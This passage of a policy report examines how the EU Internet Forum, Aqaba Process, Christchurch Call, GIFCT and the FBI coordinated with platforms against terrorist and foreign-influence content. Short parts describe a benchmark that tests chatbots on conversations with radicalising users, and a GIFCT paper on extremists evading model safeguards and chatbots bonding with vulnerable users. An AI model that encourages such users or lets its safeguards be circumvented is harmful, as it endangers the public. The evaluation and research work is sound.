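Regulators have since used the law against companies that had long cooperated with the Commission. In November 2024 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decided that TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Instagram were exposed to terrorist content, according to its *Terrorist Content Online Regulation*. Such a finding obliges a company to take specific measures against the content. Twitter and Facebook, whose parent company owns Instagram, had sent people to the dinner in 2014.

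The Forum may have prepared the way for this law or delayed it. The argument that it prepared the way rests on staff and procedures. Europol's referral unit spent years finding content, explaining its reasons and learning whom to contact at each company. After the Regulation was introduced, the same unit took charge of a system to help apply it, according to a text republished by RIEAS, a Greek research institute. Article 14(5) of the Regulation requires a company that learns of terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life to inform the authorities promptly, and the Commission revised the voluntary protocol in 2023 partly to explain how it fits with the Regulation.

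The argument that the Forum delayed legislation rests mostly on dates. Almost five years passed between the Forum's announcement and the proposal for a law, and almost four more before the law applied. Removing content remained voluntary throughout. In October 2020, Tech Against Terrorism (2020) listed four EU schemes, including the referral unit, the Forum and the protocol, none of which could compel a company to delete anything. A government that can point to regular meetings faces less pressure to legislate, and companies that prefer requests to orders have a reason to keep attending.

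But none of this shows that the Commission would have proposed a law earlier without the Forum. The Forum did not stop the proposal from going ahead, and the Commission continued with both after 2018. Krasenberg's *Preventing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Online*, written in 2019 while the EU was still negotiating the law, treated the Forum as cooperation needed in addition to the legislative proposals rather than as a substitute for them. The evidence that the Forum prepared the law is therefore better than the evidence that the Forum delayed it, although it may have done some of both.

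The Forum also remained useful alongside binding rules. In its counter-terrorism strategy of February 2026, the Commission foresaw a possible revision of the Regulation by the end of the year. It still regarded voluntary cooperation, including through the Forum, as indispensable, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update February 2026* (2026). Unlike a removal order, a warning can be sent before anyone has posted the content.

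### An AI developer joins

The French AI developer Mistral AI joined the Forum on 4 June 2024, together with Amazon, SoundCloud, Dailymotion and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research and campaign organisation that studies extremism. Seventeen digital companies were already members, according to Agence Europe's *Fight against illegal content, five new organisations join EU Internet Forum*. Until then, the Forum had publicly described AI mainly as a moderation tool. In 2019 Avramopoulos credited the Forum with demonstrating the use of AI against terrorism and cited reports from Facebook, Google and Twitter that around 99 per cent of removals were automated.

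Much less is public about the Forum's work on generative AI since Mistral joined. Neither the Commission nor the Irish government mentions it in its account of the ministerial meeting of March 2026. Participants discussed the recruitment of minors, antisemitism and anti-Muslim hatred. They agreed on joint "action days" to find and remove illegal content, and on a guide for police and platforms about "nihilistic" extremism, a violent movement that draws in children as both victims and perpetrators.

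The Forum's tools also suit a platform better than a model developer. A platform can search its service for the links and hashtags that police circulate in a crisis. Mistral would have more use for the kind of warning at issue in the hospital case, which includes the user's wording and account details. The 2023 factsheet on the protocol does not list user wording or account details among the things members exchange.

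## The Aqaba Process and the Christchurch Call: diplomacy with technology companies

Jordan and New Zealand had much less legal power over the large American platforms than the European Commission did, and they used diplomacy. Since 2015, Jordan's King Abdullah II has gathered heads of state and security chiefs in closed meetings known as the Aqaba Process. In May 2019, two months after the attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call, a published list of promises by governments and companies. Both initiatives were meant to keep terrorists from exploiting the internet.

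### The Aqaba Process

Jordan runs the Process in rounds, each on a region or theme and often co-hosted with another country. The Process is not based on a treaty, and attendance changes from round to round. The October 2025 round in Rome was about West Africa. According to the Royal Hashemite Court's *King, Italy PM chair new round of Aqaba Process meetings in Rome* (2025), leaders, officials and officers came from 22 countries besides Jordan and Italy, and NATO, the EU and Interpol also sent representatives.

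The United States hosted a round of the Aqaba Meetings on terrorists' abuse of technology on 26 February 2019, seventeen days before the Christchurch attack. The Royal Hashemite Court's *King participates in Aqaba Meetings hosted by US* (2019) reports that political and security officials, international organisations and "technology firms" discussed how to stop extremists from spreading propaganda through the internet and social media. It names no company and reports no decision.

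On 15 May 2019, before the Paris summit that launched the Call, the king and New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, co-chaired a roundtable with technology executives. The Royal Hashemite Court's *King, New Zealand PM co-chair roundtable on countering abuse of technology* summarises the talks in one general sentence about the need for joint action. The Court's account of the summit, *King participates in high-level meeting on Christchurch Call to Action*, lists Microsoft, Twitter, Google, YouTube, Amazon and Facebook among those present, and says that some of them welcomed a plan for experts to meet in Jordan that June.

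Almost everything public about these meetings comes from the convener. The Jordan Times' *His Majesty co-chairs roundtable on countering tech abuse to promote extremism* (2019) covered the Paris roundtable by repeating the Court's statement. Jordan News' *The Aqaba Process Moves to the Balkans* offers some analysis, but it is an opinion piece, mostly about interfaith cooperation. There appears to be no independent account of what companies and governments told each other at an Aqaba round, so outsiders can't tell whether participants shared details such as a suspect's name or a new propaganda technique, or only gave speeches.

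The Court claims that the Christchurch Call "reaffirms the importance" of the Aqaba Process. The Call names the Process twice, but only in lists, first among existing efforts such as the EU Internet Forum and then among places for later talks.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, represented the industry at several other rounds. Its executive director joined one held by video link during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the Royal Hashemite Court's *King chairs new round of Aqaba Process meetings*. GIFCT also sent representatives to a round on East Africa, which the Court describes in *King participates in new Aqaba Process round on East Africa*. The Court did not report what GIFCT contributed to either round. The attendance list for Rome includes neither GIFCT nor any technology company. Company chief executives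 attended a round at the Sandhurst military academy in February 2026, but its subject was drones and airspace, according to theRoyal Hashemite Court's *King chairs new round of Aqaba Process initiative in UK* (2026).

### The attack of 15 March 2019

The gunman killed 51 people and injured dozens more, according to *Christchurch Call*, by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. He broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Most of the figures on the video come from *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, a post by Facebook's vice president of product management (Rosen, 2019).

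The live broadcast had fewer than 200 views. Facebook says no user reported it until 12 minutes after it ended, although Pulse Ghana quotes a journalist, Jared Holt, who said he had reported it during the attack. Facebook did not respond faster to the report it recorded, because at the time it prioritized reports about recently ended broadcasts only if they concerned suicide, and this user had given another reason. Police received the first emergency call at 1:41 p.m. and contacted Facebook at 2:29, according to *Facebook admits its AI failed to flag the New Zealand terror attack* (Youn, 2019). Facebook says it removed the video within minutes of the police contacting it, so the original stayed up for about fifty minutes after the first emergency call.

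By then the video had about 4,000 views, and a user of the message board 8chan had already posted a link to a copy on another site. Over the next 24 hours Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies during upload and removed about 300,000 others, roughly one in five of the total, that had got through. Its software looked for matches to known videos, but some people edited the footage to evade this check, and others filmed their television screens or recorded their computer screens. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well.

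Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told ABC News that blocking copies of the Christchurch video was harder than dealing with Islamic State. Companies had infiltrated that group's Telegram channels, so they could find a new video and block it before anyone uploaded it elsewhere. The Christchurch copies did not come from a single channel. Each platform was discovering new versions that the others also needed to recognise, so an arrangement between one government and one company would not have solved the problem.

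### What governments and companies promised

The Call contains 25 voluntary commitments, according to AEI's *Online Violent Content After Five Years of the Christchurch Call*. They fall into three groups.

| Who made the promise | Examples |
|---|---|
| Governments | Enforce laws against terrorist content in keeping with human rights; encourage ethical reporting of attacks |
| Companies | Prevent uploads and remove content at once; reduce the risks of livestreaming; review algorithms that may steer users towards such content; publish regular figures |
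| Both | Prepare a rapid joint response to attacks, possibly through a shared crisis protocol; help smaller platforms; recognise the role of civil society |

The text sets no penalties or numerical targets. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the request that companies explain their rules and let users appeal, but found some of the measures for governments loosely defined.

The Christchurch Call is a public document that came out of private negotiations. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed by Its Multistakeholder*, New Zealand and France settled the wording with the companies, consulted civil society only once the text was final, and then accepted no changes. The leaders then endorsed it in a closed session.

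Seventeen governments and eight companies backed the Call at its launch, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call*. The United States refused, although it had hosted the Aqaba round on the same subject less than three months earlier. It had also joined a 2017 G7 statement with almost the same policies for governments, as DFRLab's *The Christchurch Call and the Failure of U.S. Leadership* points out. The United States did not join the Call until 2021. By May of that year, the Call had 55 governments but only ten companies, according to New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Case Study*.

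### Whom to call after an attack

In September 2019, at the United Nations in New York, Ardern announced a crisis response protocol for the Call. Scoop's *Christchurch Call* describes the protocol as shared expectations of "exactly who to contact" after another attack like the one in Christchurch. Ardern said that New Zealand had been "left scrambling" in March. That December, Google and YouTube hosted a two-day workshop in Wellington, where companies, governments and civil society experts tested the protocol on a series of invented attacks, according to *Shared Crisis Response Protocol* (Ardern, 2019).

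Other bodies were writing procedures at the same time. *How NZ responds to online crises*, from New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs, links the country's three-level process to the protocols of the Call, the EU and GIFCT. In 2022 New Zealand led an effort to map the gaps and overlaps between such procedures, which appears in GIFCT's *Crisis Response Protocols* (2022).

There is little evidence that the protocol works. Christopher Luxon, a later prime minister, credited it with helping after a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, according to Newstalk ZB's *Christchurch Call achievements defended but tech experts question its future*. The streaming service Twitch cut off the Buffalo broadcast within two minutes, as Kramer (2022) recounts in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, but copies spread on other platforms. Twitch was acting on its own service,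 and neither account shows that a call through the protocol prompted it to act.

Tech Against Terrorism, which had helped test the EU's protocol, was much more critical. Its director, Adam Hadley, told a summit of the Call's leaders that they had already found the collective response to crises inadequate at their previous summit. Hadley thought very little had changed, because governments and companies had taken days or weeks to respond to the attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

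### The advisers who assessed the signatories

New Zealand and France had responded to the complaints about consultation by creating the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, a volunteer body to advise governments and companies on keeping their promises. It grew to more than fifty civil society organisations and individuals. In 2022 the network began assessing whether governments and companies were keeping those promises, using surveys and its own research. This was the first independent evaluation, although the founders had earlier run a *Christchurch Call community consultation* on the same question.

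The main source for what happened next is the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023). The Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, belonged to the network and quit over the affair. By its account, the network sent finished reports to the governments concerned, and senior government and company staff who had not taken part in the evaluation objected. The network then heard that if it published, some countries would refuse to deal with it, and dealings with others would become "more senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members voted to withhold the reports.

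This account comes from a member who left in protest but also praised the good faith of France and New Zealand. It is not quite complete, because a New Zealand library catalogue lists the Christchurch Call Advisory Network's twenty-page *Christchurch Call evaluation report* (2023), dated the same month as the withdrawal. The report is catalogued as a pilot covering a "selective sample" of supporters. Perhaps the network published general findings and withheld the reports on individual governments. Either way, the advisers gave up some independence to keep their access, even though the Call had made public promises that they could measure.

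### A foundation, and a test for chatbots

On 1 July 2024 New Zealand handed the Call's coordination to a non-governmental organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation. Wolbers (2024) argued in *The Christchurch Call to Action Loses Its Government Funding* that the government might influence companies more by giving up control. But the Foundation relies on contributions from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, according to CADE's *New Zealand transforms Christchurch Call into tech-supported NGO*. Its purpose includes advancing the promises made by these same companies.

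The Foundation has since moved into AI. In 2026 it built a benchmark called Elevate with Digital Public Square, a partner organisation, to test how chatbots respond to users who may be drifting towards violent extremism. Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers write messages that a vulnerable user might send, based on public evidence about real extremists, and a panel of experts checks them.
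2. A simulated user holds a conversation of several turns with the chatbot, because safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer.
3. Judges score the conversation against agreed criteria.

In some test conversations the user seeks information and the chatbot has to notice when to refuse, while in others the user airs a grievance and the chatbot must avoid making it more extreme. Mackenzie Rice of the Foundation told Jankowicz (2026), in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, that the team had tested 11 chatbots. Governments, platforms, researchers and civil society groups helped shape the criteria in workshops. Because both they and the judges disagreed about what counts as harm at such an early stage, a majority of the judges decides whether a chatbot fails a conversation.

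The Call's mixed membership was useful here, since no single group could have settled where the line should be. But the benchmark doesn't give anyone a channel for reporting a dangerous user. Windeler and Rice cite the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, which the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT. They write that OpenAI did not contact local police, despite recommendations from its safety team. A chatbot that scored better on Elevate might be less likely to encourage such a person, but someone at the company would still have to decide whether to warn the police. The Call's crisis protocol would not have helped either, since it is for the hours after an attack.

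### Private talks and public promises

Secrecy made it easier to take part. The United States could host a closed discussion in February 2019 without accepting the commitments it refused in May, and the companies could bargain over wording before the public saw it. New Zealand still kept some of its candid views private after the Call was public. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2023) released a Cabinet paper on the Call that praises a system, evidently GIFCT's, for identifying footage during an attack. The next lines are redacted under legal exemptions for frank opinions and for negotiations.

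The Christchurch Call published its commitments, so outsiders could judge the signatories against them. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network's *Open Letter* (2020) urged France, Germany and the European Commission to respect the Call as Europe prepared new measures on extremist content. The Christchurch Call Advisory Network (2024) later accused governments and technology companies of acting against their commitments during the war in Gaza. These protests may have changed nothing, but outsiders could not make similar ones about the Aqaba Process, because it has published no comparable list of commitments.

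Little can be confidently credited to the Aqaba Process. The Royal Court says that Ardern and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, praised it for improving coordination between countries and companies, but gives no example. If the February 2019 round produced a list of emergency contacts, the list evidently did not reach New Zealand in time. That is weak evidence against the Process, since the Court does not say whether New Zealand attended or whether anyone at the round meant to draw up such a list.

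The Call more plausibly led to one change, GIFCT's conversion from a company-run group into an independent organisation. The Call asked companies to invest in GIFCT and expand it, and they announced the overhaul four months later at a meeting about the Call. The Observer Research Foundation's *One Year Since the Christchurch Call to Action* counts this among the Call's accomplishments. But within a week of the attack, well before the Call existed, Facebook had promised to expand its work with other companies through GIFCT and to cooperate better in a crisis. The attack alone might have produced some of the reform, though perhaps not GIFCT's independence, which Facebook had not mentioned.

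## The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism: a shared procedure for live attacks

Companies run the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), and governments only advise it. Its members share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, and since 2019 they have had a joint procedure for the hours after an attack. GIFCT publishes more about its emergencies than the EU Internet Forum or the Christchurch Call does, including a dated list of activations.

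Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) on 26 June 2017. *Four Tech Giants Team Up to Fight Terrorism* (Huddleston, 2017) reports that they hoped to make their services "hostile to terrorists and violent extremists". The companies already worked together in the EU Internet Forum, and GIFCT's *About Our Leadership* describes the forum as building on that cooperation. It was first governed by an executive committee of senior staff from the four companies. GIFCT became an independent non-profit after the Christchurch attack, but the founders kept control of its board.

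### Who decides and who advises

Three of the five seats on the Operating Board belong to Meta (Facebook's parent company), Microsoft and YouTube, according to GIFCT's *Governance*. The members elect companies to the other two seats each year, and chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. GIFCT listed the fourth founder, Twitter (now X), on the board in April 2024, but the company left the forum in 2025.

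Governments and international bodies sit on GIFCT's Independent Advisory Committee, but they must be in the minority and may not hold the chair. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have seats, as do the European Commission's home affairs department and the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate. The Commission, France and New Zealand also convene forums of their own. The committee advises the board but makes no decisions, and the board reviews the committee's membership. In one report, the committee asked GIFCT to consult it earlier about the date, place and agenda of a summit. These arrangements are changing. GIFCT's *News & Updates* announced a different way of working with outsiders in October 2026 and a new Independent Advisory Council in November.

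A company that wants to join must publicly ban terrorist activity on its service, handle users' reports and appeals, and regularly publish figures on the content it removes. It must also commit to human rights, support civil society groups that oppose extremism, and show interest in technical tools such as GIFCT's database. GIFCT's staff help applicants meet these conditions free of charge. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) counts three platforms that published their first transparency report in 2025 while working with the staff, and six that publicly committed to human rights. Outsiders can check these results because the documents are public.

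GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. It held its yearly meeting that November "strictly under the Chatham House Rule", according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025).

### How members share a fingerprint instead of a video

A company that finds a terrorist video could warn its competitors by sending them a copy, but this would spread the video further and might expose the user who posted it. GIFCT's members exchange hashes instead. A hash is a short string of digits that a program calculates from a file. The 2025 report sets out the procedure:

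1. A member finds a terrorist image or video on its own service and calculates the hash.
2. If the item fits GIFCT's taxonomy, an agreed list of categories, the member adds the hash and a label to the shared database. The file and the user's details stay with the company.
3. When somebody uploads a file to another member's service, that company calculates its hash and looks for a match in the database.
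4. If there is a match, the second company flags the file for a human reviewer and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

A cryptographic hash, the simplest kind, matches only exact copies. If somebody crops the video or changes one pixel, the hash is completely different and the edited copy is missed. A perceptual hash describes roughly what the picture looks like. A basic version shrinks the picture to a grid of 64 grey squares and writes 1 for each square brighter than average and 0 for each darker one. A small logo in the corner might change three of the 64 digits. The program counts the digits that differ and reports a match if there are fewer than, say, ten.

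A generous limit catches more edited copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar. Perceptual hashes also take more computing power to produce, store and use, as GIFCT's *Insight* explains, so members combine several kinds. Even a perfect match does not show whether the footage is being used as propaganda or in a news report, which is one reason for the human reviewer.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items, nearly all of them images and videos. Members added about 123,500 hashes during the year, but the number of distinct items barely changed. Most of the new hashes may have been for versions of items already in the database, or members may have removed about as many items as they added.

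The original database covered only groups on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019, and later their manifestos and branded propaganda. By the end of 2025, about three quarters of the labels for types of behaviour were for glorifying terrorist acts.

About 13 per cent of the hashes are labelled with a particular attack. The killing of one man in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 of these, the Christchurch attack for 90,772, and an attack on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, for three. These figures mainly reflect how many altered versions of the footage people made and how many of them members hashed. They do not measure the death toll or how widely the footage spread.

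### Buffalo, May 2022

The shared procedure began as a single type of alert, the Content Incident Protocol. GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* lists four conditions for activating it: there was a terrorist or mass-violence event, the attacker or an accomplice had produced video of it, the video showed murder or attempted murder, and the video was on a member's service or almost certain to reach one. The Operating Board formally decided whether to activate the protocol.

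On 14 May 2022 a gunman streamed his attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief published on 23 June, gives the fullest account of the response. GIFCT and its members were already exchanging news of the shooting when GIFCT activated the protocol at 4:52 p.m. local time. It alerted every member, who could then share hashes of the attacker's video, of images from it and of material showing his manifesto. GIFCT also alerted the advisory committee and the US government, as the government of the affected country.

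GIFCT closed the protocol at 6:31 p.m. the next day, after 25 hours and 39 minutes. It based the decision on the time since the shooting and on what members told it about attempts to upload new versions. Members could still add hashes after that.

During the activation, members added about 870 visually distinct items (740 images and 130 videos). GIFCT counts files as one item if they look the same, or almost the same, to a person, so one man's material had turned into hundreds of different versions and fragments in about a day. By the end of 2025, the Buffalo label covered 46,280 hashes. That figure isn't comparable with the 870 because it counts every hash separately, but members probably kept adding hashes well after the activation ended.

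GIFCT acknowledged some of its failings. The year before, it had promised to add hashes of manifestos in PDF form and of web addresses that lead to terrorist content, but neither was ready. Members therefore had no shared way to recognise a link to a copy on a site outside GIFCT. GIFCT also said it was small and had limited capacity to notice attacks, and it was testing services that could alert it sooner. It has since added PDFs, but web addresses have taken longer. Its plans for 2026, four years after the Buffalo attack, included a discussion among members about rules for sharing them.

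The debrief omits two figures that an outsider would need to judge the response. It does not give the time of the attack or of the first alert, so a reader cannot work out how long activation took. It also does not estimate how many uploads members blocked because of hashes shared by other members. A working group's guidance, published by GIFCT (2023), recommended that GIFCT record the time taken to activate and that companies separate removals due to shared hashes from those due to their own tools. The 2025 report gives neither figure.

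The results looked better in a later case, a school shooting in Perry, Iowa, in January 2024. Members found copies quickly and the video did not circulate widely on their services, according to GIFCT's *CIP Activated in Response to Mass Violence Event in Perry, Iowa*. The Perry label covers only 41 hashes, which GIFCT attributes to limited attempts to alter the footage. The protocol may therefore have worked well, or it may have faced few attempts to evade it.

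### Why GIFCT replaced its alarms

By 2021 the framework had three levels, which depended mainly on what the attacker had recorded. The highest was the Content Incident Protocol, followed by the Content Incident, which covered photographs, sound or text by the attacker. The lowest, the Incident, covered events with unclear footage or a large online following. GIFCT lists the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel as an Incident.

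In 2024 a working group reviewed the system with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, a research centre. According to GIFCT's summary, participants expected more AI-generated content around attacks and saw more violence by people who had radicalised themselves or who belonged to movements that try to hasten the collapse of society. The old levels suited neither problem very well. A convincing fake video of an attack can spread as fast as a real one, but it is not the attacker's own footage. An attacker who films nothing may still have left years of posts on several platforms.

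In September 2025 GIFCT retired all three levels. It credited an independent review as well as the working group, and GIFCT (2025) presented the new framework as simpler and able to deal with a broader range of harms. The new types are not ranked:

- **Perpetrator Content Incident:** the attacker or an accomplice has produced material about the attack. This type lets members share hashes of that material, and it still needs a formal decision by the board.
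- **Digital Footprint Incident:** the attacker was very active online but made no recording of the attack. Members compare what they know, and GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* gives the aim as discovering the attacker's tactics.
- **Incident Advisory:** the facts are very unclear, or the event has no obvious end. GIFCT can change it to another type once more is known.

GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity*, the full record, lists 63 activations as of 10 November 2026. The first column of places combines the new Perpetrator Content Incident with the two older types for attackers' material.

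| Year | Attacker's own content | Digital Footprint | Incident or Incident Advisory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Christchurch (prototype), Halle | | | 2 |
| 2020 | Glendale | | | 1 |
| 2021 | | | Amsterdam, Kabul, Kunduz | 3 |
| 2022 | Buffalo, Udaipur, Memphis | | Colleyville, Washington, Mogadishu, Bratislava | 7 |
| 2023 | Louisville | | Michigan, Sderot | 3 |
| 2024 | Perry, Levittown, Eskişehir, Volgograd | | Moscow | 5 |
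| 2025 | Pirkkala, Moscow Oblast | Evergreen | New Orleans, Nashville, Palm Springs, Washington, Minneapolis, Orem, Dallas, Crumpsall, Jakarta, Delhi, Sydney | 14 |
| 2026, to 10 November | Trescore Balneario, San Diego, Montreal, Schongau, Zagreb, Banga, Rome, Umhlali, Bistrița, Kuching | Lázaro Cárdenas, Kahramanmaraş, Washington, Banting, Fagersta, Torreón, Leszczydół-Nowiny | Niamey, Tumbler Ridge, London (twice), Tacloban City, Berlin, Bang Khu Wiang, Zamboanga City, Hammoud, Trappes, Krakow | 28 |

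The list has errors or gaps. GIFCT (2025) counted seven activations in 2024, including one for Mumbai in February and one for Aleppo in December, neither of which is on the list. The list also dates the stabbings in Eskişehir, Turkey, to 21 August 2024, while GIFCT's other accounts give 12 August.

GIFCT activated the framework twice as often in roughly the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Ten of the 2026 activations concerned an attacker's own content, compared with thirteen in the previous seven years combined. There may have been more such attacks, but GIFCT also has more members whose services can carry the material, and it changed the criteria. We can't tell from the list of activations alone how much each of these contributed. Most incidents don't lead to an activation. In 2025, members told each other about 113 incidents of offline violence, and GIFCT activated the framework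 for 14.

### Errors that outsiders cannot see

Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement can use the database, so outside researchers cannot check whether it lists a documentary or a lawful protest video. Members can mark whether they agree with another member's entry, but only about 2 per cent of hashes have any such feedback, nearly all of it favourable.

Hashes also become harder to check over time. Privacy law requires companies to delete old content eventually. A member that no longer has a file may remove its hash, but GIFCT describes this as the member's choice, so a hash could stay in the database after the member can no longer view the original file. The 2025 report says that nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash, although the previous year's report said only that this was "extremely difficult".

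GIFCT requires members to allow appeals, so users can appeal to the platform that removed their post. But a different company may have made the error, and GIFCT holds no personal data it could use to trace the people affected by a bad entry.

Critics have been concerned about bias as well as mistakes. GIFCT commissioned BSR, a consultancy, to examine its effect on human rights. One of the main findings of BSR's *Human Rights Assessment* (2021), as GIFCT reported in a review of the taxonomy that year, was that many of the people BSR consulted thought the database's narrow scope reflected a disproportionate focus on Islamist rather than white supremacist material. GIFCT widened the taxonomy partly in response. It now publishes the share of hashes for each type of behaviour and each attack, but not for each ideology, so outsiders can't tell how far the balance has changed.

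### A cartel, or a channel for governments?

GIFCT's members have more than five billion monthly users combined. When companies of this size agree on what counts as terrorist content, a video that one of them lists can disappear from many of the places people might have seen it. Critics compare this to a cartel because competitors are setting common limits on speech that no legislature has approved.

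GIFCT replies that members share information but do not agree on removals. Adding a hash does not delete anything elsewhere, and each company applies its own terms. This differs from a common blacklist, but how much depends on what happens after a match. GIFCT describes a process that includes a human reviewer, but it also says that each platform decides how to use the database. A small company with few moderators has good reason to trust an entry that came from Meta or YouTube. Without figures on how often members reject a match, outsiders cannot tell how independent these decisions are.

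The charge about governments is harder to assess. Governments have no vote on the board and no access to the database. But a government list of sanctioned groups initially determined what went into the database, and GIFCT contacts the affected government when it activates the procedure for an attacker's content. GIFCT's *Annual and Transparency Report 2023* (2024) had a section on requests from law enforcement. The next two reports have no such section, though readers would want to know even if police had made no requests. None of this proves that officials direct removals. Judging by its published procedures, GIFCT does not pass on police requests to remove particular items, unlike Europol's referral unit.

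GIFCT has responded to its critics mostly through disclosure and changes in practice. It has published seven yearly reports, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026), and trained members in human rights. In 2024 it had START, an American research consortium on terrorism, review the database with members and experts from six government and civil society organisations. The review produced recommendations for better transparency and accuracy, according to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*. The two elected board seats follow a recommendation by BSR, but the first holders took them up more than four years after BSR's assessment.

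GIFCT also runs exercises to rehearse its response to attacks. The one at Europol in September 2019 used a six-part scenario to test GIFCT's protocol alongside the EU's. One exercise in 2022 examined how a response might affect the rights of users and victims, and another tested communication among members. In October 2024 GIFCT led an exercise in Lyon at an expert meeting that the Aqaba Process hosted. The exercise is one of the few concrete activities on record for any Aqaba meeting. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) draws on lessons from earlier exercises. It advises teams to contact only those who must act during an attack and the 24 hours after it, and to put accuracy before speed. Putting accuracy first can delay warnings, which GIFCT exists mainly to send quickly, but a false alarm could lead dozens of companies to remove the wrong video.

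None of these measures can keep a member from leaving. GIFCT said that X left to focus on its own trust and safety work. The 2024 report lists X among the companies using the database or preparing to use it, but the 2025 report does not. Other members take part only in some activities, since a member can attend the meetings and receive the alerts without contributing hashes. The 2025 report lists 23 companies and services as connected to the database or connecting to it, and none of the seven companies that joined that year is among them.

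### AI developers and the limits of a hash

Anthropic was one of those seven newcomers. Microsoft, Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, also develop large AI models, but they had been in GIFCT since long before Anthropic joined, for other reasons. GIFCT counts five members that offer AI services. OpenAI did not join in 2024 or 2025.

In December 2025, GIFCT published a paper by a working group of companies, officials and civil society experts on how extremists use AI (GIFCT, 2025). The paper cites attacks in New Orleans, Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Pirkkala, Finland, where the attackers reportedly used AI in planning. GIFCT had activated its framework for all of these attacks except the one in Las Vegas. The group ranked threats by likelihood and impact. It rated help with planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks as less likely but more harmful than help with ordinary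 weapons and tactics. The group also worried about chatbots that imitate extremists and build an emotional bond with vulnerable users. It considered recruitment with AI less common so far. The rankings are based on the participants' judgement and known cases, not measurement.

The paper finds that misuse often begins with small signs that look harmless alone, such as an attempt to get round a model's safeguards. It warns that companies will keep reacting late unless they share intelligence across platforms, and that small AI firms have the fewest resources to do so. Hashes would not help much here. A propaganda image made with AI can go into the database once found, but a conversation with a chatbot is usually private and different every time. In the hospital case, the attackers could defeat a hash of their wording by rephrasing it.

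The Digital Footprint Incident comes closer to what AI developers need because members can compare an attacker's activity on several services, but it starts only after an attack. In June 2025, OpenAI identified the account of the person later suspected in the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Arab News' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026). GIFCT's Incident Advisory is dated 11 February 2026, about eight months later. Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that OpenAI then promised a direct contact point for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly break its rules on violence. The contact point would connect OpenAI with Canadian police but would not involve other developers.

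GIFCT (2026) announced three working groups for the following year, none of them about AI. The most relevant, on "signals", is to study how members could share more than hashes, including how users move between platforms. The AI paper calls mapping these movements critical, but warns that privacy and the platforms' technical limits make it difficult.

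## US government meetings with platforms on election interference

Governments only advise GIFCT, but US federal agencies themselves organized meetings with platforms about foreign interference in elections. The meetings were a response to Russia's attempts to influence the 2016 presidential election through hacking and social media campaigns. The FBI met companies regularly from late 2018 until mid-2023, when it stopped because of a lawsuit that accused officials of pressing platforms to remove lawful speech. In 2025 a new attorney general disbanded the FBI unit responsible for the work.

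Much of what is public about the FBI's role comes from the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Justice’s Efforts to Coordinate Information Sharing* (2024). The inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, conducted 93 interviews, some with staff of four platforms, and read the FBI's messages to companies from the three months before the 2020 election. The review relied on the FBI to provide every relevant file. It did not cover the 2022 election or anything the FBI told platforms about Americans.

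### How the meetings began

Before 2016 the FBI mostly contacted social media companies about fraud, terrorism and crimes against children. When the Russian campaign became public, the companies came to the FBI to find out what had happened. In 2017 the FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force to deal with covert campaigns by foreign governments. The task force worked only on Russia at first and added China, Iran and other countries after the 2018 midterm elections.

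At first, the FBI offered classified information that few company employees had clearance to read and that the companies could not act on. The companies also complained that the FBI kept asking for information and gave none. In 2018 the FBI began sending unclassified leads without asking for anything in return. One company called this a "key trust building moment" because the leads were specific enough to use.

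The FBI's San Francisco office then arranged quarterly meetings. The FBI met each company separately so that the company's staff could discuss their problems without competitors in the room. In the three months before the November 2020 election, it held 29 such meetings with 13 companies.

The Department of Homeland Security took part through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which met regularly with the industry. When local election officials reported a post they considered disinformation about voting in their area, CISA would forward it to the platform, a practice known as "switchboarding". According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), these messages typically stated that CISA would not reward or punish a company for how it handled the report.

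### From a warning to a takedown

The inspector general describes how a lead on a foreign operation reached a platform and what could come back:

1. An intelligence agency learns of the operation and removes any details that would expose its sources. Some agency staff work inside the FBI, which speeds this up.
2. The FBI gives the company identifiers such as account names, email addresses, websites and IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet).
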